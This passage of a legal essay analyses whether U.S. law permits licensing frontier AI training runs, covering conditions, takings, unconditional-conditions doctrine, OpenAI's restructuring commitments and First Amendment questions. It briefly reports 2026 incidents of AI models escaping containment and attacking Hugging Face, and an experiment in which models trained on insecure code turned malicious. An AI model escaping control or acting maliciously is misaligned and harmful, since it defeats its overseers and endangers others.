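In that lawsuit, California has to prove that OpenAI's conduct is dangerous. Under a licensing requirement, OpenAI would have to show before it started training that its precautions were adequate. An opponent can fairly ask what justifies shifting the burden. Unlike the effects of dynamite, a model's behavior isn't known before the model exists.

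The incidents of 2026 resolve this only partly, because they involved agents that could use tools. A model that is still learning to predict text in a sealed data center can't attack anyone, so at that stage the state's case rests mainly on the risk of theft. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The complaint may be fair, but it is also a good argument for a rule that binds every laboratory.

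### The power to ban

A bolder theory holds that if the state may ban an activity, it may also allow it on any terms it likes, and so need not justify each condition. On this view, a developer given conditional permission is better off than under a ban and has no cause for complaint.

The classic statement comes from *McAuliffe v. New Bedford* (1892), decided by the highest court in Massachusetts. The mayor had dismissed a policeman, John McAuliffe, for breaking a rule against political canvassing. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on that court, wrote that McAuliffe might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

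If Congress has the power to ban frontier training outright, as Sanders and Casar propose until their new department is ready, then by Holmes's reasoning it could license training only for companies that promise never to criticize the president. A company might well prefer that promise to a ban. But the government would be using the company's pressing need for a license to prevent criticism that it has no power to prohibit.

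Under the Supreme Court's unconstitutional conditions doctrine, government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. An early case, *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926), concerned a company that hauled citrus fruit under a private contract. California would let it use the highways for this business only if it accepted the duties of a common carrier, which must serve the general public. The state argued that it could close its roads to such businesses altogether. Over a dissent by Justice Holmes, the Court reasoned that if a state could require a company to give up one constitutional right in exchange for a favor, the state could require the company to give up all of them.

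Courts have since stopped protecting most of the economic freedom at stake in *Frost*, but they apply its reasoning to other rights. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas public college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticized its governing board. He had no tenure, and the college could have let him go for many reasons or for none. The Court held that the college still could not do so to punish his speech, and sent the case back so he could try to prove that it had.

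The doctrine allows some conditions that affect a right. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate people they were trying to help. The Court said Congress may decide which activities its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. It struck down the requirement, six to two, because a group can't profess a belief for a grant and then abandon it for everything else.

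McAuliffe, the policeman fired for political activity, might still lose today, since the Supreme Court upheld limits on political campaigning by federal employees in 1973. But the Court first weighed the government's reasons for those limits, which Holmes had thought unnecessary. An AI licensing office would likewise have to justify any condition that restricted a right. The government's power to ban training would support a condition only where no such right was involved, and even then the government would have to justify the ban by pointing to the danger of training.

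### Duties in return for permission

Under the exchange theory, a license is a bargain. The state offers a valuable permission, publishes the terms in advance and keeps them relevant to a legitimate aim. The applicant may decline, but if it accepts, it can't later claim that the state took what the applicant had agreed to give.

The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*. Before selling a pesticide, a company must register it with the federal government, which requires submitting safety studies. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies, objected when Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consult them while evaluating competitors' products and disclose some of the data to the public. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. It then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected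 when it submitted each study, which depended on the date of submission.

| Date of submission | What the statute said at the time | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about use or disclosure by the agency | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency may not disclose data marked as trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without permission | Yes, if it breaks that promise |
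| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients; for most other data, payment from competitors for fifteen years; public access to safety data | No, within those terms |

Before 1972, the government had not promised confidentiality, and a company in a heavily regulated industry could not assume that officials would keep its studies secret. Between 1972 and October 1978, the government explicitly promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise would be a taking of Monsanto's property. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block the program, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it applied. The Court held that giving up data voluntarily, on terms rationally related to a legitimate interest and in return for the advantages of registration, "can hardly be called a taking". Monsanto could instead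 keep its data secret by selling the pesticide only abroad.

A training license statute could say that evaluators will read a developer's training logs and that officials may publish their findings on safety. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that applied on those terms would struggle to claim later that it expected secrecy. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes the case as something of a road map for lawmakers, who can protect a disclosure rule by refusing to promise secrecy. He also reports that scholars disagree about how far this works. Some think a company has no claim unless the statute promised secrecy, while others think that making a company give up its secrets to get a license is itself an unconstitutional condition.

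AI developers could likewise seek compensation if Congress promised to keep safety cases confidential and later ordered officials to publish the ones already filed. The statute should also state what the applicant gets in return. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define a laboratory's "entitlement" to develop a model and say when it begins. The arrangement would hardly be an exchange if officials could add duties halfway through a training run, after the developer had spent most of the money.

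The theory is weakest in its claim that permission is a benefit from the state. A developer can object that it bought its own chips and needs no favor to use them. The Supreme Court took a similar objection seriously in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A program dating from the 1930s required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season and 30% in the next, to keep prices up. When the Horne family refused, the government demanded the value of the missing raisins plus a penalty, nearly $700,000 in all.

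Eight justices found that the program was a taking of the growers' raisins. The government relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the growers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins when they could have sold their grapes for wine. The Court answered that selling produce across state lines is a basic use of one's property, not a special benefit for which the government may demand something in return. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous chemicals, which raisins are not.

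After *Horne*, the exchange theory depends partly on whether training a frontier model is more like selling pesticides or selling raisins. The answer has to come from the hazard theory, and Congress probably can't settle the question just by declaring that training is a privilege. The pesticide comparison is strong for a model that can get into other companies' computers, and weak for a harmless model that is covered because it crossed a fixed threshold. *Horne* also concerned the loss of the goods themselves, so it is a greater threat to a duty to hand over weights or data than to a duty to guard them.

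### Corporate charters and public businesses

The public privilege theory bases conditions on the company's position rather than its activity. A corporation owes its legal existence to the state, and its shareholders have limited liability, meaning that they can lose their investment but usually don't have to pay the company's debts. Some businesses also hold a position that the public depends on. Under this theory, the state may require such companies to train models safely in return.

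The argument about dependence goes back to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled the Chicago grain elevators that much of the Midwest's harvest had to pass through, and they agreed on prices. Illinois capped their charges and required them to hold licenses. Ira Munn and his partner ignored both rules and were fined $100. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that a business "affected with a public interest" must accept public control.

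Judges then spent decades deciding which businesses qualified. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made new ice companies prove a need for more ice before getting a license, because it considered making ice an ordinary private business. The Court almost entirely abandoned the distinction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), when it upheld a grocer's conviction for selling milk below the state's minimum price. It explained that there is no closed list of public businesses and that a state may regulate any industry for an adequate reason.

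*Nebbia* makes it easier to regulate AI companies, but it also makes the theory mostly unnecessary. If the state can regulate any business for an adequate reason, it gains nothing by showing that the public depends on chatbots. It still needs an adequate reason, which for a training license is safety. Dependence would matter more if the state wanted to cap prices or make developers serve every customer.

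The argument from corporate charters also has a practical weakness. A company can choose the state that charters it, and can move its charter without moving its engineers, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. A strict Delaware rule might therefore drive companies out of Delaware without making any training run safer. Congress could prevent this by requiring a federal charter, as Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 for all companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. But the Constitution would limit the conditions of a federal charter too. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court held that the state cannot take away a company's freedom of speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation.

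### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

A charter gives the state much more leverage when a company began as a charity. OpenAI was founded as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and it later proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act to protect a charity's assets, so the plan depended on neither of them objecting. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity.

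OpenAI dropped its first plan after the two officials intervened, and placed its business in a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Jennings required as a condition of not objecting. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the interests of stockholders. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

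The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI contains similar terms and cites the state's law on supervising charities, but it gives officials more ways to monitor the company. Senior managers must be available to meet officials every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in its mission, and must pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. Disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco.

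OpenAI accepted these safety duties in return for something it wanted, without any AI statute, but they fall well short of a license to train. The restructuring is complete, so the attorneys general have no continuing permission to revoke, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The safety committee's clearest power is over releases. It also reviews "model development", and the company promised it a contractual right to approve actions relating to safety and security. But Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run.

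Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That now looks too strong, since the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, or that anyone told it about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit also had a year to appoint a second director from outside the company's board, and it named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critics' site *OpenAI Report Card*.

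Both states have since used stronger tools. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California sued both the company and its nonprofit, but the statutes on the first page of the lawsuit concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not charities. This choice suggests that, after an actual attack, California had more to gain from ordinary law against dangerous conduct than from the bargain.

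The two attorneys general would not have the same leverage over other developers. They could not have demanded these terms from Google or Meta, which have no charity to restructure.

One of California's terms has little to do with safety. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' other duties, and Attorney General Rob Bonta listed this among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025). He could argue that a local headquarters keeps a charity within reach of his office, but the memorandum also mentions jobs and tax revenue. An official whose consent is valuable will always be tempted to ask for such benefits.

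### Connection and proportionality

The Supreme Court has set its most precise limits on extra demands of this kind in cases about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and would allow it only if the family let the public walk along the beach behind it. The Court found no connection between the blocked view and the condition, because letting people already on the beach walk along it would not help people on the road see the ocean.

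Justice Scalia compared the condition to a law that forbids shouting "fire" in a crowded theater but exempts anyone who pays the state $100. The state may ban the shouting, and it may raise taxes, but once it sells exemptions, the ban no longer protects the audience and only raises money.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also required "rough proportionality" between the size of a demand and the effects of the proposed project. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply store in Oregon, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land, partly for flood control and partly for a bicycle path. Both demands were connected to the project because a bigger store and a paved parking lot would increase runoff and traffic. But the Court put the burden of showing proportionality on the city, which had shown only that the path "could" replace some car trips.

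Two later cases made these tests harder to avoid. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and officials denied his permit. The Court held that the tests cover demands for money, and that an applicant can challenge a demand even if he refused it and was denied the permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a Californian had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 to put a prefabricated house on his land. The county argued that the tests did not apply because the fee came from legislation rather than an official's decision about his house. All nine justices rejected that argument, but they left open whether a fee imposed on a whole class of properties must be tailored as closely as a demand made of one owner.

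Courts have not settled whether the tests apply to a license to train. The tests protect people from having to give up property without compensation, so they don't apply to a condition that the state could impose by direct order without paying, such as a duty to lock the server room. The Court said in 1999 that it had not extended the proportionality test beyond demands on land development. Then, in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it said that reasonable inspections required as a condition of a permit, license or registration should easily pass both tests, citing pesticides, drugs and nuclear materials. This implies that the tests do cover licenses outside land use, but the case was about union organizers entering farms, so the remark does not bind lower courts.

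The uncertainty affects who has to prove what. If the tests apply, officials must show a connection and a reasonable fit. Under *Dent* and *Monsanto*, they need only a rational link to a legitimate aim, and judges rarely find that link missing.

### Five conditions put to the test

A duty to protect the weights satisfies either standard. The state could impose it by ordinary regulation, since it takes nothing from the developer, and preventing theft is one of the main reasons for licensing training. The cost might become disproportionate if officials demanded defenses against foreign intelligence services for every run just above the threshold, even for models those services would not want. Security requirements that tighten as capabilities grow would avoid this problem. A duty to deposit a copy of the weights with the government would be much harder to defend, because it looks more like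 the raisin program and would give thieves a second place to steal from.

A safety-case requirement also passes if the developer has to argue only that this run, in this data center, is contained and secure. That argument is clearly connected to the training being licensed, and regulators in other industries demand similar documents. A duty to prove that the finished model will never cause a catastrophe may fail under *Dent*, which requires that applicants be able to meet a condition by reasonable effort. If Westover's doubts about safety cases are justified, that duty would amount to a ban. Congress might have the power to enact a ban openly, but an agency that Congress told only to license training could not easily defend a condition that no applicant can meet.

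Resident evaluators intrude more on the developer's rights, because a company can normally keep strangers off its property. In *Cedar Point* the Court found a taking where California let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Evaluators on site for all 87 days of the earlier example run would spend far more time there. Requiring their access would probably still not be a taking, because they would be checking the danger that the license exists to control, and the Court excepted reasonable safety inspections for that reason. Their access should match that purpose. They need to see the training logs, security controls and shutdown tests, and to attend meetings about them. A right to attend pricing meetings, or to stay for years after the company had stopped training large models, would be disproportionate. Whether evaluators would need a warrant is a separate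 question.

The standards lead to different results when a license requires public disclosure of training data. Requiring a company to tell the licensing office what data it used is easy to justify, since officials may want to know whether the data included, say, instructions for growing dangerous viruses. Requiring it to tell the public is only loosely connected to safety and can even increase the danger, because, as Musser explains, knowing how a company collects its data can help an attacker plant harmful examples in it. A requirement to publish a general summary would probably still pass, because the summary reveals little of value. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend a California law requiring such a summary, after xAI failed to show that the law threatened any trade secret.

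Requiring developers to publish the full training dataset would probably fail a proportionality test, because officials could get nearly all the safety benefit by inspecting it privately. The condition might survive under *Monsanto* alone if the statute announced it in advance and a judge could see some rational purpose in it. Congress made pesticide companies' safety data public so that people could judge the products around them, and a legislature could give the same reason for publishing AI training data. But most of a training set reveals much less about safety than a toxicity study does. A carefully drafted statute would require companies to publish the results of safety tests and let officials keep the training data confidential.

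A political neutrality condition fails whether or not a model's answers are protected speech. Suppose a license required every model to treat the two main parties equally in its answers. If those answers are protected speech, the condition resembles a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, which the Supreme Court unanimously struck down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It would also reach far outside the licensed activity, like the pledge against prostitution, because the government would be using its control over training to dictate what a company's product tells the public for years afterwards. If the answers are not protected speech, the condition is still unconnected to theft, escape or weapons.

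Defenders of such a rule could point to broadcasting. Federal regulators once required licensed stations to cover public issues fairly, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It relied on the scarcity of frequencies, since two stations can't use the same one in the same place without interfering with each other. Training runs don't interfere with each other in that way. Chips are expensive, but in *Tornillo* the Court struck down the Florida law despite the high cost of starting a newspaper.

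The government has more freedom to set conditions as a customer than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An agency may choose the kind of chatbot its own staff will use, much as Congress may choose which health programs to fund. The agency could not use the same standards to decide who may train a model for the public.

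## Whether a training license restrains speech

A duty of political neutrality would be unconstitutional whether or not training a model counts as speech. If training does count, the license itself could also violate the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. If a license restrains no speech, the state needs only a rational reason for it. Otherwise courts will demand a stronger reason and perhaps special procedures.

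Making and using a model could involve speech at six points: writing the source code, devising the training algorithms, carrying out the training run, producing the weights, generating outputs, and reading those outputs. A court could protect some of these and not others, and a training license directly restricts only the training run.

### Source code and algorithms

American export rules once treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it, as an essay on Lawfare recounts. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were speech, because programmers write source code in a language that people can read. The court called the licensing rule an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule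 or order that stops speech before it happens.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It also faulted the export rules for letting officials refuse a license on vague grounds, setting no firm deadline and allowing no meaningful review in court. The panel did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and it declined to say that all software is expressive. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no new ruling followed. Opponents of AI licensing can therefore use the panel's reasoning but can't cite the opinion as precedent.

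*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains a precedent in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It told the lower court to reconsider the export rules, without striking them down, and said that what the code can do matters when judges weigh the government's interest in national security.

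In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, under a copyright law that bans such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted the program's unlocking function, regardless of what the code might also convey to programmers. The same court had gone further a year earlier in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, when it upheld a registration requirement for people selling software that signaled when to trade currency futures. The sellers wanted customers to follow the signals without thinking, so the court treated the signals as triggers for action rather than speech.

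Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach in graduate courses. Mark (2025) presents an earlier version of their analysis, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point rather than the final word. Even if Mark and Scher are right, a training license would not restrict the algorithms themselves. A professor could still publish her training code and lecture on it, and would need permission only to run it on something like 100,000 chips.

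### The run itself

The free speech group FIRE argues that making a model is also a form of expression. Its *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* says the First Amendment protects developers' choices in selecting training data and fine-tuning a model to get the outputs they want. The argument has some merit, because a company that trains on more poetry and less advertising is choosing material much as an editor does. But a license based on computing power and security would let the company train on any material it chose, and would restrict only the scale of the training run and the security conditions at the facility.

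Opponents could make a stronger argument from a tax case. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth a year, so in 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Although ink is not speech, a state that can put special burdens on what the press needs, and apply them to only a few large papers, can use them to punish its critics. A licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also single out a particular industry and a few of its largest companies.

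The government's reply is that AI models, unlike ink, can be used to break into computers. In the Minnesota ink tax case, the Court left room for a law to single out a business if some special feature of that business justifies it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that singled out TikTok by name and forced its Chinese owner to sell the platform or shut it down in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that the danger of China collecting data on 170 million Americans justified the law, and no justice dissented. A court could likewise assume that a training license burdens speech and then ask whether the danger justifies the burden.

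### The weights

Mark and Scher think the weights themselves probably fall outside the First Amendment. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers are instructions for a machine, not a way of communicating with people. That makes them more like object code than like Snuffle's source code.

Their argument relies too much on whether people can read the weights. The court in *Corley* remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Researchers also use software to find patterns in weights, and they publish weights so that others can build on the work. Since developers train a language model on a body of speech, as another essay on Lawfare explains, an opponent could argue that the model is itself a form of speech. A better reason to doubt that weights are speech is that nobody composed them to say something, the way a novelist composes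 a novel.

The dispute matters far more to a developer who wants to publish weights than to one who wants to keep them secret. A duty to protect a file from theft doesn't restrict its owner's speech. If a training license also barred the developer from ever publishing the weights, it would raise the question that *Bernstein* left unsettled.

### Outputs, and the right to read them

Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no constitutional rights. Its maker designed it to say almost anything, including things the maker has never thought of or would reject, so the output is no more the maker's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. The output is not the user's speech either, because the user asked for an answer rather than a repetition of their own words.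 A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company has no speech right in the output.

One objection is that readers have rights too. Salib is replying to several scholars, including Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to the words of foreign propagandists, who have no First Amendment rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held back communist mail from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down this rule because the requirement burdened the addressee. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot about tax policy has a right to the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it.

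Salib accepts that listeners have an interest but thinks it deserves weaker protection. He argues that if outputs are like speech from someone without rights, the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to regulate them. If they are tools for producing speech, like loudspeakers, he thinks courts should apply an intermediate standard. The first test seems too easy for the government to meet. It comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which officials refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Courts defer to the government far more on immigration than on what people may read at home. Salib's argument about the makers is persuasive, but he probably gives too little weight to readers' interests.

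The few rulings so far are inconclusive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 are protected speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

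In *Garcia*, the company quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written "in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The mother's lawyers cited a 1980s case about Blackie, a cat that could supposedly talk. The city of Augusta, Georgia, had made Blackie's owners buy a business license because they took money from passers-by. The appeals court upheld the requirement and noted that the cat had no right to free speech. That point is fair, but the comparison with chatbots is limited because nobody in Augusta was relying on Blackie for information.

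Critics of Judge Conway's ruling worry about how governments would use the power it implies. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating outputs as speech is clearly better than letting officials decide which answers a model may give. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a free speech advocate warns that without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. Salib's weaker protection might not stop such an order. That risk is a good reason to protect outputs against political control, but it doesn't justify treating everything a model does as speech. Even FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* concedes that an agent acting in the world may raise different issues from a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom.

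A later decision gives Salib some indirect support. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors. Meta and other companies had argued that the feeds were their own expression, but the judge compared them to "a mirror" of each user's apparent interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. A chatbot also adapts to its user, but it writes new text instead of sorting other people's posts, so the comparison is loose. FIRE cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In one, over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow is contesting OpenAI's free speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. An appeals court will probably have to rule soon.

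### Licensed speakers after *Chiles*

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed a tradition that defenders of AI licensing might hope to rely on, the states' long practice of licensing people whose work consists largely of talking, such as lawyers and therapists. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it argued that the law regulated professional conduct. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that eight justices disagreed, at least for a counselor who only talks to her clients. They held that the law discriminated by viewpoint and had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court sent the case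 back but strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct "just because a government says so" (quoted in ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). Congress therefore can't avoid the First Amendment by describing a model's answers as a product feature or a license condition. But Kaley Chiles, the counselor in the case, was challenging a limit on what she could tell clients, and did not claim a right to practice without a license. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the reasoning threatens licensing and malpractice rules more broadly, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*. Even on her reading, the threatened rules govern what professionals say, which is very different from requiring locks on a data center.

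### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

Courts are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. In a classic prior restraint, the government forbids a particular publication, as when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. It lost because it couldn't show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979, a district court did stop a magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

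An administrative prior restraint requires everyone to get an official's permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction anyway because the procedure itself was dangerous. A censor's job is to censor, and an exhibitor may give up on a film rather than pursue a long appeal.

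The Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide, or go to court, within a short fixed period. A court must then rule promptly, and any restraint before its ruling may only preserve the status quo. The government must also bring the case and prove that the film is unprotected. In a 1971 case about photographs seized by customs officers, the Court read time limits into the law: 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 more for that court to decide.

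Those limits would allow a delay of up to 74 days for the 87-day run in the earlier example. A developer could accept that if it knew the date in advance. A licensing office would find the burden of proof much harder to accept. A training license puts that burden on the developer, whereas *Freedman* would make officials prove to a judge that the developer's precautions are inadequate. An office with a dozen engineers would often lose to a company with thousands, or decide not to bring the case.

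The office can probably avoid the *Freedman* procedure if its licensing criteria have nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), activists for legalizing marijuana challenged a rule that required a permit for park events of more than fifty people. The Court held unanimously that the procedure does not apply to a permit system that does not depend on what people say. Such a system still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts check their decisions, since an official with unlimited discretion can punish a speaker under the pretext of protecting the park.

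The federal government's current AI arrangements would have difficulty meeting even that standard. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the unpublished review framework covers. In the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a critic reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said it would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The critic fears that any administration could use such powers against a company whose model it found "too woke".

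In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses weights, even though courts haven't settled whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher likewise tell lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. For a training license, published criteria, a fixed deadline and quick access to a judge would add little burden and would improve the system in any case. Congress should hesitate to go further and shift the burden of proof, because that would give up much of what distinguishes a license from an emergency order.

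### A statute about computing power and security

Suppose Congress forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless the developer shows that it can protect the weights, contain the model and stop the run. A court could find that the law regulates conduct and require only a rational basis, which the danger of theft or escape would easily provide. A more cautious court would assume some burden on speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

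The law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important government interests. The government must also show that the danger is real and not conjectural, which was difficult in 2023 and has been much easier since the attack on Hugging Face. The law is weakest on its threshold, which would cover some harmless models. But intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive rule, and the developer of a harmless model could get a license by meeting the same security requirements as other developers.

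Capability tests complicate this, because somebody has to read a half-trained model's answers to find out whether it can help design a virus, and an opponent could say that officials are now judging content. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule on billboards was not based on content merely because officials had to read a sign to apply it. The action required after an alarming result seems more important. The law still regulates security if it requires tighter security, but it regulates what the model may say if the developer must make the model unable to discuss viruses.

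### A statute about what the model may say

The office might be allowed to refuse a license unless the developer shows that the model will not produce "harmful or misleading" answers. If courts protect outputs, even if only for readers' sake, this condition would restrict speech based on its content. It would face strict scrutiny and the full *Freedman* procedure, and would almost certainly fail. "Misleading" could describe much political speech, so the word would give officials discretion of a kind the Court has refused to allow since its film censorship cases.

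The statute would also be awkward to apply before training. The model has no answers yet, so officials would have to inspect the developer's choice of texts or its written plans for the model's character. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents, sometimes called AI constitutions, that set out the values their models should have. Lawfare notes that these documents play a functional role in making the models. An official who approved or rejected one would be ruling on a written statement of ethical views. FIRE's argument about expressive choices is weak against a rule on computing power, but it would be very strong against this kind of review.

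Congress might still be able to impose a narrower rule that requires developers to prevent a model from giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because the ban covered only help given in coordination with the groups or under their direction, while a chatbot answers students as well as terrorists. Salib, applying his weaker tests, also thinks rules against deadly outputs are the most likely to be upheld. He expects that rules against deception would need more careful drafting and that rules against bigotry would face the biggest challenges.

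Mark and Scher raise the further difficulty that training a model to avoid one kind of answer can change its other answers. In one experiment, some models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also worsen a model's political bias. A developer could then complain that a rule about weapons had changed its model's answers about taxes. The rule would be easier to defend if it let the developer choose how to comply, for example by filtering requests about pathogens.

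### Why the stage matters

The same office would face a much harder case if it licensed release. By then, a developer has something definite to publish and people are waiting to use it. A refusal would prevent researchers from getting the weights and readers from getting the model's answers, so the reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Lamont* applies fully. Before training, nobody has written or asked for anything in particular. The Supreme Court's cases on the right to receive information also presuppose a willing speaker, and there is no model yet to supply one.

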